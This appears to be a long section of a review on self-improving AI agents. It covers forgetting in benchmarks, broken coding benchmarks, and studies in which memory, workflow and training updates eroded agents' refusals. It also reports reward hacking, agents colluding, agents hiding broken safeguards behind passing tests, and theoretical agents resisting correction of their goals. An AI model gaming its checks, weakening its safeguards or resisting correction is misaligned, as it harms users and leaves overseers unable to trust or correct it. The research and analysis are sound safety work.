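The most striking losses came from tasks that looked alike but required opposite behaviour. In the first block of one sequence, users left out details that the agent needed, so it had to ask for them. In the second block, users supplied everything, and unnecessary questions counted against the agent. GEPA's accuracy on requests with missing details was 15.5 points above its starting level after the first block, but only 2.5 points above it after the second. The agent asked a question on 29.8% of these requests after the first block and 11.2% after the second. ReasoningBank's gain shrank from 12.5 points to 4.5, because 52% of the notes it retrieved for these requests now came from tasks where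 users had supplied everything.

GEPA also lost lessons by shortening its prompt. When one sequence moved from database questions to other tools, GEPA condensed seven sections of database advice from 3,386 characters to 1,034. When the four kinds of task were mixed instead of presented in blocks, GEPA's final gain on that sequence fell from 5.8 points to 0.9.

Chen and colleagues conclude that these methods gain learning at the expense of stability. The large reversals support this, but the general correlation between learning and forgetting is weaker evidence than it looks. Both are calculated from A_k, so a score that is too high by luck increases both measurements. Measured forgetting also can't be negative, so random errors in the scores don't cancel out in its average. The starting agent's score on one group of database questions varied from 50.7% to 52.5% between sequences, so differences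 of a point or two may be noise.

Several benchmarks now test learning across a series of tasks. According to *Building Self-Evolving Agents via Experience-Driven Lifelong Learning* (2025), LifelongAgentBench was the first to do so with interdependent tasks, mostly in technical areas such as databases and operating systems. The paper's own benchmark, StuLife, adds a personal context that changes over time. *EvoLink-Bench* (2026) also uses long series of interdependent tasks. *Beyond Endpoint Performance* (2026) introduces EvoPathBench, which evaluates both an agent's final score and how it acquires its notes and skills.

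Jiang, Ma and colleagues (2026) measure success and token use over a sequence of tasks in *SEA-Eval*. They found that, on a single task, one agent framework could use up to 31.2 times as many tokens as another with a similar success rate. An agent that solves the same tasks with steadily fewer tokens has also learned something, which its success rate alone would not show.

### Which change caused the gain?

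Each run of a self-improvement process can take a different path, because an early lucky edit affects all later ones. Testing one finished agent on more tasks measures that agent more precisely, but doesn't show how the process usually turns out. In the hyperagent experiments, transferring a task agent produced a gain of 0.56 in one run and none in two others. If the final scores of separate runs have a standard deviation of 5 points, for example, the difference between two methods has a standard error of about 7 points with one run each and about 3 points with five runs each. Ren and colleagues therefore recommend several runs with different random seeds, the numbers that determine a program's random choices.

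Testing on other tasks and models helps show what the agent learned. Ren and colleagues recommend private tasks, or tasks written after the model's training data ends. If a scaffold works with several models, its advice is probably general. A scaffold that works with only one model may still be useful, but it probably compensates for that model's weaknesses.

If a judge supplied the learning signal, the final evaluation needs a different judge, because the agent may have learned to get higher scores from the first one without getting better at the task. Ren and colleagues suggest using a stronger model or different scoring criteria, and checking the judge's scores on tasks that a program can grade. They also recommend reporting the judge's computing budget separately. A judge with more time or better tools may give different scores even if the agent hasn't changed.

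When an update changes several components, researchers can restore one old component at a time and rerun the same tasks. If the billing agent has a new prompt, a new memory and a new tool, this takes three extra tests. But the results can mislead when two components do the same job. If both the prompt and the converter contain the date rule, restoring the old version of either one may leave the score unchanged. Each change would then appear useless, even though undoing both would bring back the old mistake. Testing every combination of old and new components would reveal this, but it requires eight versions of the agent for three components and 1,024 for ten.

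### Faulty and leaked coding tasks

Even a careful comparison depends on the quality of the tasks. DGM and ReasoningBank both reported gains on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 problems that engineers had already checked for quality. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that at least six engineers reviewed each of 138 harder problems, which the model o3 hadn't solved consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious faults in 59.4% of these, or about 82 problems, which is about 16% of the whole benchmark.

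Some tests were too narrow. In one task, the tests imported a function called get_annotation, a name the problem description never mentioned, so a correct solution with a different function name failed. Other tests were too broad, such as one that checked fixes for three problems when the description mentioned only one.

Narrow tests can distort self-improvement as well as measurement. If the improver sees the error message, it can save the lesson "define a function called get_annotation", which would raise the score without making the agent better at programming. A held-out set would expose this trick, but it would be less likely to expose a habit that helps with faulty tests in general, such as guessing the names a project's developers would have chosen.

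A model may also have seen a task or its solution during training. OpenAI found signs of this in GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, each of which could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the task description for some tasks. In one task, the tests required a parameter that the description didn't clearly ask for, and GPT-5.2 recalled it from a later release of the software.

If the model stays fixed, it has memorized the same material before and after a scaffold update, so leakage alone doesn't explain a gain. But an update could help the model use that material, for example by adding an instruction to consider how later versions of a project work. This would raise the score on public software without improving the agent's work on the company's private billing code. DGM also improved on Polyglot after evolving on SWE-bench, which is some evidence that its gains didn't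 come only from such effects, although Polyglot's exercises are public too.

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, then withdrew the recommendation after a second audit. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken. A review by AI agents and researchers flagged 200 tasks, and a review by engineers flagged 249. The engineers found that 9.4% of all tasks had low-coverage tests, which let incomplete fixes pass, as their main fault, compared with 4.1% in the agent-assisted review. Low-coverage tests are especially harmful during self-improvement because they reward an agent for stopping early.

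The best pass rate on SWE-bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. A model that passed every sound task and every low-coverage task, but no other broken ones, would score only about 75 to 77%. The top model must therefore have also passed some tasks with overly strict tests or inadequate descriptions, perhaps by guessing the missing requirements or remembering the solutions. A self-improving agent could raise its score further by getting better at guessing or remembering.

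### Why safety needs its own tests

A capability score measures only whether the agent completes its tasks. Suppose the billing agent's prompt tells it to ask before deleting customer records, and an update removes that line to save space. Tests of date conversion will give the same result as before. The overall score may even rise, because the agent no longer stops to ask.

Something similar happened in Chen and colleagues' experiment, but with helpfulness rather than safety. As GEPA's agent lost the habit of asking for missing details, its accuracy on requests with complete details rose to 6.5 points above its starting level. A test with only complete requests would have shown a clear improvement.

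Ren and colleagues recommend tracking violations of safety rules and rare severe failures after each update, alongside the average score. This requires tasks in which the right action is to refuse, ask or stop, and enough of them to catch rare failures. If an update makes the agent delete a record without permission in one of every 1,000 relevant tasks, a test with 100 such tasks will miss the problem about 90% of the time. An update also needs to meet a separate minimum standard for safety before it is accepted, because in a combined average, ten more correct invoices could outweigh one deleted customer account.

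## What goes wrong when updates are made without human review?

An agent that installs its own updates can make hundreds of changes to itself before a person reviews any of them. Some of these changes may do harm because the learning signal was faulty, because they damaged something nobody measured, or because they included false or hostile input from someone else.

Suppose the billing agent also answers customers' questions and learns from their ratings. Customers give it five stars when it cancels a late fee and two stars when it explains the fee, so it saves the lesson "cancel late fees". Its ratings rise and the company loses money. The problem is the ratings themselves, so a stricter acceptance test that used them would approve the update too.

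In other cases the signal is correct but incomplete. A programmer deleting test invoices tells the agent to stop asking for confirmation before each deletion. The agent saves this as a general preference, and later clean-ups go faster, as the programmer wanted. A month later, it deletes a real customer's account without asking.

Outside input can cause harm even when everyone is honest. Suppose a supplier's handbook wrongly counts the first day of the year as day 0. If the agent saves this as a fact, every date it writes for that supplier will be off by one day. A fraudster could get a false account number into the agent's notes in much the same way.

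### Safety before and after self-improvement

In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) tested whether existing self-improvement methods made agents less safe, a decline they call "misevolution". They looked at changes to the agents' model parameters, memory, tools and workflow (the sequence of steps that an agent or group of agents follows). Many of the tests used requests that an agent should refuse.

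The table shows one result each for parameters, memory and workflow, in percent. Higher numbers are safer. The last column shows the result after the researchers applied a simple remedy.

| Update | Measure | Before | After | With remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters (Absolute Zero, 7B base model) | Safe responses to harmful requests | 64.0 | 59.5 | 62.8 |
| Memory (SE-Agent) | Refusals to write malicious code | 99.4 | 54.4 | 66.9 |
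| Workflow (AFlow) | Refusals to write malicious code | 36.3 | 5.6 | 13.1 |

Safety scores on HarmBench, a set of 400 harmful requests, fell by 4.5 to 7.8 percentage points for all four Absolute Zero models that Shao and colleagues tested. The two models that specialise in code nearly stopped refusing to write malicious software, with refusal rates falling from 31.3% to 0.6% and from 32.5% to 5.0%.

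The coding puzzles the models set themselves contained nothing explicitly harmful, so the models didn't become less safe by learning from bad examples. To look for the cause, Shao and colleagues took the correct solutions from one model's self-training and trained the model on them with ordinary supervised fine-tuning instead of reinforcement learning. Its safe-response rate, 70.5% at the start, fell to 63.5% with reinforcement learning and to 52.3% with fine-tuning. The researchers suggest that optimisation pressure may be the main cause. The comparison shows that reinforcement learning isn't the only kind of training that weakens safety, but both versions optimise the model for coding, so it can't show whether the decline comes from optimisation pressure or the choice of task.

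Absolute Zero starts from base models, which have had little safety training to lose. *Safe Evolution with Circuit Anchors* (2026) used instruction-tuned models from the Qwen, Gemma and Llama families and found a larger effect. Refusal rates fell by roughly 25 points, to between 70% and 75%, over 500 steps of self-training with either of two algorithms, one of which was Absolute Zero.

Shao and colleagues tested the effect of memory on SE-Agent, a coding agent that writes down strategies from its earlier attempts. Using the 480-billion-parameter Qwen3-Coder, it spent three rounds fixing bugs from SWE-bench Verified. Its success rate on a sample of 50 bugs rose from 46% to 60%. But with the same strategies in its input, it refused only 54.4% of requests for malicious code and fully carried out 20.6%, up from 0.6% before. The model's weights had not changed, so the stored text alone caused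 the difference.

AFlow, the method in the workflow test, searches for a better sequence of steps. After 20 rounds on programming exercises, its accuracy rose from 81.6% to 93.3%. The winning workflow generates three solutions and has the model choose among them, which does not look dangerous. But when the request was malicious, the model tended to choose a detailed working solution over a harmless imitation.

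A rough calculation suggests how three attempts can produce this effect. If each attempt independently has a 36.3% chance of being a refusal, and the selection step picks any solution over a refusal, the agent refuses only when all three attempts do:

0.363³ ≈ 0.048

That is 4.8%, close to the 5.6% that Shao and colleagues measured. The attempts aren't really independent, but the model's own tendency to help may hardly have changed. A human reviewer would probably have approved this workflow before installation.

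Reusing saved tools brought a different risk. In 25 pairs of tasks, an agent first did a harmless task, for which it could write and save a tool, and then a similar task where security mattered. Across eight models, the agents acted unsafely in 56% to 76% of the second tasks, averaging 65.5%. Some failures came from flawed tools and others from careless use of sound ones. In a separate example, an agent wrote a tool to remove names and phone numbers from customer records, then used it on medical records, where it left in ages and postcodes that could identify patients. The 65.5% measures how often reuse ended badly, but not how much better the agents would have done by writing a new tool each time.

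The remedies took little effort but only partly worked. For the parameters, the researchers ran DPO on 1,000 pairs of safer and less safe answers, which recovered about three-quarters of the loss. For SE-Agent, they added an instruction to treat memories as references and decide independently, which recovered 12.5 of the 45 lost points without reducing the number of bugs it fixed in the 50-bug sample. For the workflow, they told the selection step to avoid harmful solutions. This helped a little, but as Shao and colleagues point out, someone first had to find the step causing the trouble.

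### Learning from good ratings

Shao and colleagues also tested what happens when high ratings reward the wrong action. They wrote 40 cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance, each with a history of actions and ratings followed by a new request. In one medical case, the history showed that patients preferred reassurance to being told to go to hospital. Gemini 2.5 Pro then suggested deep breathing to a new patient who had been shot.

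None of the seven models acted unsafely without the history, but with it their average rate of unsafe actions was 71.8%. The rate varied widely between models. In one run, the language model used as a judge found that Gemini 2.5 Pro acted unsafely in 39 of 40 cases and GPT-5 in 14 of 40. Human judges agreed to within one case for both. Claude Sonnet 4 sent the man with the gunshot wound to hospital, explaining that the low ratings probably came from patients who hadn't needed emergency care. Telling the models to treat their memories only as references reduced the average rate of unsafe actions to 51.4%.

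The researchers wrote these histories to make the wrong action look successful, so the test shows how models respond to a misleading record, but not how often ordinary work produces one. In a second experiment, the record developed on its own over 100 simulated customer conversations. The agent's behaviour on ten test questions was stable for more than 50 conversations, then suddenly got worse at around the 60th. Shortly before, it had granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating, and learned to associate refunds with ratings. The experiment used only ten questions and simulated customers, so it is weak evidence of how common this is. But it shows that an agent can pass several safety checks in a row and fail the next one because of a single conversation.

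Real systems have exploited their signals too, as Cursor's Composer did with its broken tool calls. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, one variant of the coding agent satisfied a check without fixing the fault the check was meant to detect.

A model that learns one bad habit may develop others. Shao and colleagues cite research on "emergent misalignment", in which fine-tuning a model on insecure code also made it misbehave in unrelated areas. A self-improving agent might reinforce its own insecure code without anyone noticing, which could have the same effect. But people deliberately chose the bad examples in that research, so it doesn't show that an agent would gather enough of them by itself.

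### When experience outweighs training

An agent's recent rewards may conflict with the behaviour its developers trained into it. Han, Xiong and colleagues (2025) argue in *Alignment Tipping Process* that the agent can then abandon the trained behaviour for what was rewarded, and that this change can reinforce itself.

In one experiment, a model could solve mathematics problems by reasoning alone, which deducted 0.2 points from its score, or with a coding tool, which deducted 0.7. A correct answer earned 1.2 points on an easy problem and 5 on a hard one. The tool's extra deduction of 0.5 points is therefore worthwhile on an easy problem only if the tool raises the chance of a correct answer by at least 42 percentage points (0.5/1.2), but on a hard problem 10 points are enough (0.5/5). The researchers trained two versions of Qwen3-4B to favour the tool, one with DPO and one with GRPO. They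 then added more and more experience of easy problems to each model's input and tested it on hard ones. The models' parameters stayed fixed during this stage.

| Model | Tool use on hard problems (%) | Accuracy on hard problems (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 45.2 → 24.8 | 54.8 → 50.3 |
| + DPO | 59.2 → 28.7 | 62.4 → 49.0 |
| + GRPO | 57.3 → 17.2 | 59.2 → 45.2 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 58.6 → 47.1 | 32.5 → 25.5 |

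The two models with extra training started out more accurate than the plain one and ended up slightly less accurate. Skipping the tool was sensible on easy problems, but carrying that habit over to hard ones was a mistake. The experiment is a good example of overgeneralising from narrow experience, but it is weaker evidence about safety, because "alignment" here means only a preference for using a tool. Accuracy also varied considerably between rounds, so the small final gap between the models may be noise.

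A second experiment put eight agents in a game where they could collude. If enough of them did, each colluder's capital grew by 20%, and if too few did, each colluder lost 20%. The others kept what they had. Colluding was therefore profitable on average whenever its chance of success was above 50%, so a single success can be enough to persuade an agent to collude. When four colluders were needed, training against collusion at first lowered its rate from 76.8% to 57.1% with DPO and 35.7% with GRPO, but the rate rose again over three rounds. In one run, five agents colluded in the first round, seven in the second and all eight in the third.

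The opposite happened when the game required six or eight colluders. The first attempts failed, and collusion often fell almost to zero. Training also held up better in a third experiment, in which groups of agents bargained over a number and had to keep pushing it in their assigned direction. The DPO-trained model rarely broke this rule in any of the six rounds, while violations by the plain model and GPT-4.1 mini increased. Whether alignment eroded in these experiments therefore depended heavily on what the environment rewarded, which the researchers had chosen.

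### Harm from harmless tasks

In *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran a larger test using memories that agents had built from real attempts at harmless tasks. They tested seven models with two existing memory methods, ReasoningBank and Agent Workflow Memory. They then gave the agents harmful requests from three benchmarks, two based on web tasks and one on a simulated household. With Agent Workflow Memory, unsafe behaviour increased in all 21 combinations of model and benchmark, by 2 to 14 percentage points.

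Longer inputs can make models less reliable, so the researchers replaced the stored experience with extra system instructions of the same length. The table shows how often agents using ReasoningBank as their memory method carried out harmful requests in BrowserART, a test for agents that use a web browser.

| Model | No experience | With experience | Same length, no experience |
|---|---|---|---|
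| GPT-4o | 37 | 51 | 38 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17 | 22 | 17 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48 | 64 | 49 |
| Qwen3-235B | 39 | 51 | 41 |
| Qwen3-8B | 65 | 79 | 68 |

The agents therefore became less safe because of the content of the experience, not its length. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to the notes that agents store after a successful task. These notes describe how to get things done, such as which button to press and which step comes next, but almost never when to stop. Retrieving more of them made the agents even less safe, and their safety did not recover in runs of more than 800 steps.

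Part of the increase has a less worrying explanation. The researchers found that in some of the cases that changed from safe to unsafe, experience had just taught the agent to write its commands in the right format. The agent had been safe before only because it couldn't carry out the request. Such cases made up as much as 17% of the changed cases in the browser test and between 18% and 39% in the household test, depending on the model.

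When agents also faced harmful tasks and stored their refusals as well as their successes, their unsafe behaviour rose much less. But they completed fewer harmless tasks, apparently because they had begun to refuse some of them.

Skills have a similar effect. *Can Benign Skills Induce Misaligned Behavior in LLM Agents?* (2026) found that, across five models and three benchmarks, skills that help with harmless tasks also led agents to take more unsafe actions when a request was harmful. Even skills curated by experts did this, and the effect grew as skills evolved through feedback from harmless tasks. Checking each action before the agent carried it out reduced unsafe actions and preserved the benefit of the skills.

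All of these tests depend on a harmful request, but *The Memory Trap* (2026) shows that agents can also misbehave after harmless ones. After a user asked an agent to skip confirmation during a routine clean-up, it skipped confirmation on high-stakes tasks too. A request for kindness led agents to endorse incorrect work, and a legitimate repair to a test led them to hide broken safeguards behind passing tests. In each case, the request was reasonable in its original context, but the agent applied it too widely. The paper also reports that stronger Claude models cheated more with memory on ImpossibleBench, a test of whether coding agents cheat. The experiments mostly covered one model family, and the researchers designed the scenarios to provoke such failures.

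### False and hostile content that stays

A false statement on a web page normally affects an agent only while the page is in its input. If the agent learns from the task, it may save the statement as a note or build it into a tool. The note often doesn't record where the information came from, so in the next session the statement looks like something the agent found out for itself. Correcting the web page then has no effect on the agent.

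Shared skills spread the problem further, because everyone who installs a contaminated skill receives the same faulty update. The skill's author may have copied the faulty part from elsewhere in good faith.

An attacker may not need direct access to an agent's files to corrupt its memory. *SEABench* (Das, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2026) cites work in which attackers did this through normal interaction alone.

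Shao and colleagues measured how well agents keep malicious code out of their own tools. They hid such code in copies of eight popular software projects, producing 371 samples, and asked six models to turn each sample into a tool. Qwen3-235B refused the most, 27 samples (7.3%), while GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B each refused one. Adding an instruction to assess safety first raised the refusal rate from 7.3% to 69.0% for Qwen3-235B and from 2.7% to 68.5% for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

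The initial rates were low partly because the original prompt told the models to rely mainly on each project's description and to use the code only for reference, which discouraged them from looking where the malicious code was. Even with the warning, nearly a third of the samples got through. All 371 samples were malicious, so the test can't show how many safe projects a more suspicious agent would reject. It also doesn't measure how long hostile code stays once it gets in, or how often it later does damage.

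### How large is the effect in ordinary use?

SEABench, a benchmark by Das and colleagues, is closer to everyday work than most of these tests. An AI assistant manages the email, calendar, finances and health records of a fictional person. It first does ordinary tasks and can update its instructions, memory or tools. The researchers then switch off learning and give it new tasks in which it could, for example, send private details to the wrong person. For comparison, a copy of the agent that never updated itself attempts the same new tasks.

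The researchers searched for safety tests that the unchanged agent would pass and the self-updating one would fail. Across every version of a task they tried during the search, the updated agents failed 1,105 of 3,435 attempts (32.2%) and the unchanged ones failed 833 (24.3%). Even this 8-point difference may be larger than it would be in ordinary use, because the researchers were looking for failures. On the 720 tests they selected, the updated agents failed 316 and the unchanged agents failed none, but this comparison is less fair because the zero is largely a result of the selection.

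The same data show that updates can make an agent safer on some tasks. In 242 cases only the unchanged agent failed, compared with 514 in which only the updated one did. Shao and colleagues found a smaller example in SEAgent, a computer-using agent not to be confused with SE-Agent. After self-training, its unsafe outcomes rose from 39.5% to 55.3% overall and from 18.2% to 71.4% on phishing websites, but fell from 44.4% to 12.5% on tasks involving CAPTCHAs.

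None of these studies found that safety improved overall. *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (2026) raises the possibility that the effects of safety training can survive further training. This may be consistent with the other results, since those effects could weaken without disappearing.

In the 720 selected tests, updates to tools and skills led to failures most often, in 55.8% of cases, compared with 38.8% for updates to instructions and 37.1% for memory. One agent wrote a tool that hid sensitive details only if the caller asked it to. Such a fault is hard to notice when the agent uses the tool, because the agent's reasoning looks normal. Das and colleagues built a monitor that reads the agent's reasoning before the agent responds. It caught 56 of 79 harmful responses and wrongly flagged 11 of 113 safe ones. For tools and skills, it caught only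 54.8% of the harmful responses, compared with about 90% for the other two kinds of update.

The average effect on safety may also be a poor guide to what happens to any one agent. *Beyond Endpoint Performance* found that losses of ability tended to occur in a small number of learning histories, so average performance could improve while a few agents became much worse. If safety losses are concentrated in the same way, most companies that let their agents update themselves might notice nothing, while a few might end up with an agent like the one that changed after a single refund. Nobody has yet followed a large number of such agents with real users for long enough to find out.

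## Why are self-improving agents hard to control?

If a company's agent starts granting unreasonable refunds, the company can turn off the agent's memory in a minute. But it may need a day to find the entry that caused the problem, and it may be unable to predict what bad lesson the agent will learn next. Controlling updates therefore involves several abilities: directing them towards what people want, predicting their effects, inspecting them, stopping them and reversing them.

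### Some kinds of control without others

The table compares three possible versions of the billing agent.

| Ability | Saves notes without approval | Trains its model nightly on customer ratings | Can rewrite its own update procedure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | Loosely, through instructions on what to save | Through the choice of reward | Only until the agent changes the procedure |
| Foresee | Often for one note, less so for fifty together | Poorly | Poorly, because later updates depend on the new procedure |
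| Inspect | Yes, as plain text | No readable trace of the lesson | Yes, as code, if someone keeps up |
| Stop | Turn memory off | Cancel the next training run | Yes, if the agent can't edit the switch |
| Reverse | Delete the note, though code based on it remains | Restore an old copy of θ and lose later lessons | Restore an earlier version, if the agent can't alter the copies |

Cursor's engineers had only some of these abilities. They chose the reward for Composer and could withhold a new version, but they didn't foresee that the model would learn to make broken tool calls.

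Ren and colleagues observe that a regression in the parameters θ is very hard to trace. Before restoring an old copy of θ, the company would have to find out which of thirty nightly training runs caused it. Restoring last week's configuration also won't bring back a customer account that the agent deleted on Tuesday.

### The argument in five premises

The argument that control is the central difficulty goes roughly like this:

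1. The measure that selects updates is imperfect.
2. Selection tends to find the measure's faults.
3. People can't read an update's effects off the change itself.
4. Updates can arrive faster than people can review them.
5. An update may alter the parts of the system that check updates.

If all five are true, an agent will accumulate changes that nobody wanted, and the people responsible for it will often be unable to tell.

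**Imperfect measures.** Measures are almost always imperfect, though some are far better than others. Some are close to perfect for a narrow purpose. For example, a program could test the date converter on all 36,525 dates from 2000 to 2099. But the company wants a more useful agent, not just a correct converter, and no list of tests covers everything its customers may ask for.

As an agent runs out of easy improvements, exploits can make up a larger share of the updates that pass its tests. Suppose 10% of the billing agent's proposed updates help, 1% exploit a gap in the tests, and the tests accept all of these and nothing else. One in eleven accepted updates is then an exploit. Once the agent has made the easy improvements, perhaps only 1% of its proposals help. Half of the accepted updates are then exploits, even though the tests and the rate of proposed exploits haven't changed. Ren and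 colleagues therefore treat a critic inside the improvement loop as an attack surface, and think its resistance to exploits usually limits how capable the agent can become.

This is only a tendency, because it requires some proposals to contain an exploit and enough selection to bring it out. The model that learned to give the same answer to every question did so only after hundreds of training steps, and stopping early avoided the collapse.

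**Hidden effects.** The premise is hard to dispute for changes to θ. Ren and colleagues add that training a model on lessons from its scaffold favours average cases and often discards rare but important ways of recovering from errors. Suppose the billing agent has learned to check for an existing refund when the payment system times out, and that these timeouts occur once in 2,000 tasks. Training could erase that habit without visibly changing the average score. Ren and colleagues conclude that any update to θ invalidates earlier safety results, so the agent needs new adversarial tests.

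For text and code, the premise is only partly true. Anyone who read "cancel late fees" in the agent's notes would expect trouble, but the harm from AFlow's workflow was much harder to foresee.

An agent can produce updates faster than a person can review them. A reviewer who spends ten minutes on each update can check 48 in an eight-hour day, while an agent that learns something from each of 500 daily tasks produces about ten times as many. The company running the agent can limit the pace by holding updates in a queue, grouping them or allowing only ten a day. But the agent will then learn more slowly, which will probably put the company at a disadvantage against competitors that review less.

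**Changes to the checks.** An agent can delete a test only if it has permission to edit the tests, and the researchers who built hyperagents withheld that permission. But file permissions don't prevent every change to the checks. In ReasoningBank, the same model attempts the tasks and judges the attempts, so a training program that updated the model would also change the judge, even if nobody edited the judge's instructions. An agent can also influence human review if the reviewers rely on records it writes.

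A software engineer could reply that most of these problems are familiar. Programmers accept changes based on incomplete tests, and they can delete a test that is inconvenient. A small edit can break a distant part of a large program, and some companies deploy code many times a day. Ordinary supervised training also shares the first three premises, since it minimises an imperfect loss and nobody can tell what the result is by inspecting the weights.

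The reply is a good answer to the claim that self-improving agents pose an entirely new problem, but these agents still differ from ordinary supervised training in two ways. First, their updates affect the experience they learn from next, whereas the examples in supervised training don't depend on what the model does. If the billing agent starts to grant more refunds, it may attract more customers who want them, and their high ratings will then reinforce its tendency to grant refunds. Second, the updated agent may also propose the next update, so a fault in how it handles invoices can spread to how it improves itself.

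### How small risks add up

Suppose each update has a 1% chance of containing a serious fault that the acceptance test misses, and that these faults are independent. The chance of at least one in 100 updates is

1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 0.63

or 63%. After 500 updates it is over 99%. The 1% is only an illustration, and nobody has a reliable figure for agents in ordinary use. The result also depends heavily on how the faults arise.

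| Assumption about 100 updates | Chance of at least one serious fault | Average number of faults |
|---|---|---|
| Independent faults, 1% each | 63% | 1.0 |
| Better tests reduce the risk to 0.1% each | 9.5% | 0.1 |
| One company in ten has weak tests and a 10% risk per update; the others have no risk | 10% | 1.0 |
| The first fault raises the risk of each later update from 1% to 5% | 63% | 2.5 |

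In the third case, faults are correlated because they share a cause. Most companies would see no faults, but a company with weak tests would have ten on average, so the 63% would be far too high for a typical company and too low for one with weak tests. In the last case, the 63% doesn't change, because it measures only whether a first fault occurs, but an agent with a faulty improver ends up with more than twice as many faults on average.

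Rollback limits how long a fault stays, but doesn't change the chance that one gets in. If each update has a 1% chance of introducing a fault, and people undo every fault after 20 further updates, the chance that at least one is active settles at 1 − 0.99^20 ≈ 18%, however long the agent runs. This assumes that people eventually notice every fault and can undo it without losing the later updates.

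### The cost of a stricter test

A company could make its test stricter with every update. If the risk falls as 1/n², from 1% for the first update to 0.25% for the second and 0.11% for the third, the total risk stays below 1.65% however many updates there are. In the single-author preprint *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems*, Scrivens (2026) asks how many good updates such a test would still let through.

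Let δ be the chance that the test accepts an unsafe update and TPR the chance that it accepts a safe one. If the scores of safe and unsafe updates each follow a normal distribution, the best possible test achieves

TPR = Φ(Φ⁻¹(δ) + Δ)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and Δ is the distance between the two average scores, in standard deviations. Suppose the company expects 100 updates and allows a total δ of 0.05, or 0.0005 for each. With Δ = 1, the test accepts only 1.1% of safe updates, so even if all 100 were safe, it would let through about one. With Δ = 3, it would let through about 39.

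Scrivens proves that if δ shrinks like 1/nᵖ for any p > 1, a test that can't fully separate safe updates from unsafe ones will accept only a finite number of improvements on average, however long the system runs. Some slower schedules avoid this limit in principle, but the test still accepts few improvements over any realistic number of updates.

The proof assumes that the updates are changes to numerical parameters, that each one is definitely safe or unsafe, and, in its main form, that the mix of safe and unsafe updates doesn't change over time. It also treats Δ as fixed, although a company can raise it by writing better tests. δ is the risk for an unsafe proposal, so if only one proposal in a hundred is unsafe, the average risk per proposal is a hundred times smaller than δ, and the company can use a more lenient test.

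A test that accepts an update only if it is mathematically proven safe avoids the trade-off, because it never accepts an unsafe update. Such a test accepted 35.2% of safe updates in an experiment with GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, but its guarantee relied on estimated constants. Proofs also need a mathematical definition of safety. For a vehicle, this might be a minimum distance from obstacles, but nobody has a mathematical definition of treating customers fairly.

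### Would an agent change its own goals?

The five premises don't require an agent to want anything. Older theory is about what an agent would do if it pursued a goal perfectly and could rewrite itself.

*Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (Ring and Orseau, 2011) models its agents on AIXI, an ideal agent that no real computer could run. Each agent has a "delusion box" that lets it alter its own inputs, and the environment can read and rewrite the agent's code. An agent that maximises reward can use the box to show itself the highest reward forever. After that, only a change to its code could threaten its reward, so under reasonable conditions it behaves exactly like an agent whose only task is to survive. Of the four types of agent compared, only the one that seeks knowledge behaved entirely as expected, presumably because false inputs would teach it nothing about the world.

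*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) studies agents that can change their own goals. A utility function u scores each situation from 0 to 1, and a discount factor γ makes later scores count for less. The result depends on two features of how the agent evaluates a change.

| Agent | Scores the future with | Predicts its actions from | Result |
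|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | Its future goal | Either its present or its future policy | Changes its goal to one that is always satisfied |
| Ignorant | Its present goal | Its present policy | May damage itself by accident |
| Realistic | Its present goal | Its future policy | Keeps its goal |

One example is a chess program that finds a bug that lets it replace its goal with "return 1", which gives every situation the top score. With a discount factor of γ, a constant score of r per move is worth r/(1 − γ) in total. Suppose γ = 0.9 and the program expects to average 0.6 per move if it keeps playing properly, for a total of 6. The hedonistic program scores the future by the new goal, under which every move would earn 1, for a total of 10, so it makes the change. The realistic program predicts that its future self would no longer try to win at chess and would earn, say, 0.1 per move by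 its current goal, for a total of about 1. It therefore leaves its goal alone.

Hibbard (2011), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, argued that under some usual assumptions, agents would not choose to modify their utility functions. In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014), he stated a version of this claim for an agent that stands outside its environment, has unlimited resources and changes itself only when it strictly gains from the change. Everitt and colleagues dropped the strict-gain requirement and proved that if a realistic agent starts with an optimal policy, every policy it later adopts will also act optimally, as judged by its original goal.

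This protects bad goals as well as good ones. Suppose the billing agent's goal is to maximise customer ratings, and the company proposes an update that also makes it protect the company's income. A realistic agent would predict that the update would lower ratings, so its present goal would give it a reason to prevent the update. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that their agent will resist such corrections. If its designers intended its goal to develop as it learned, it would also have a reason to modify itself to stop learning. The theorem also doesn't rule out the agent deceiving itself through its inputs, for instance by altering the chessboard program so that it always reports a win.

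Current agents differ from the one in the theorem, which can make any change at any time, knows what each change will do and chooses perfectly. A language model has no explicit utility function that someone could read or protect, and it usually doesn't choose the updates a training program makes to its parameters. Everitt and colleagues don't count ordinary learning as self-modification, because in their framework an agent that learns from its history follows a single policy throughout. By the same reasoning, saving a note about date formats might not count either. The theorem is a good reason to expect resistance from an agent that plans far ahead and understands its own updates, but it isn't evidence that the billing agent would resist anything.

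### Can an agent prove that its successor is safe?

To preserve its goal, an agent needs some assurance that its next version will pursue the same goal. The Gödel machine would look for a proof of this, which leads to a problem in logic.

Suppose the billing agent reasons in a formal system T, and its successor will take an action only after proving in T that the action is safe. The agent can't list every action the successor will take, so it argues that all of them will be safe because the successor acts only on proofs in T and whatever T proves is true. This argument requires T to prove that whatever T proves is true. Löb's theorem, a 1955 result in logic, rules this out. If T can prove "if T proves S, then S is true" for a statement S, then T can also prove S. If T could prove this for every statement, it could therefore prove every statement, including "deleting all invoices is safe".

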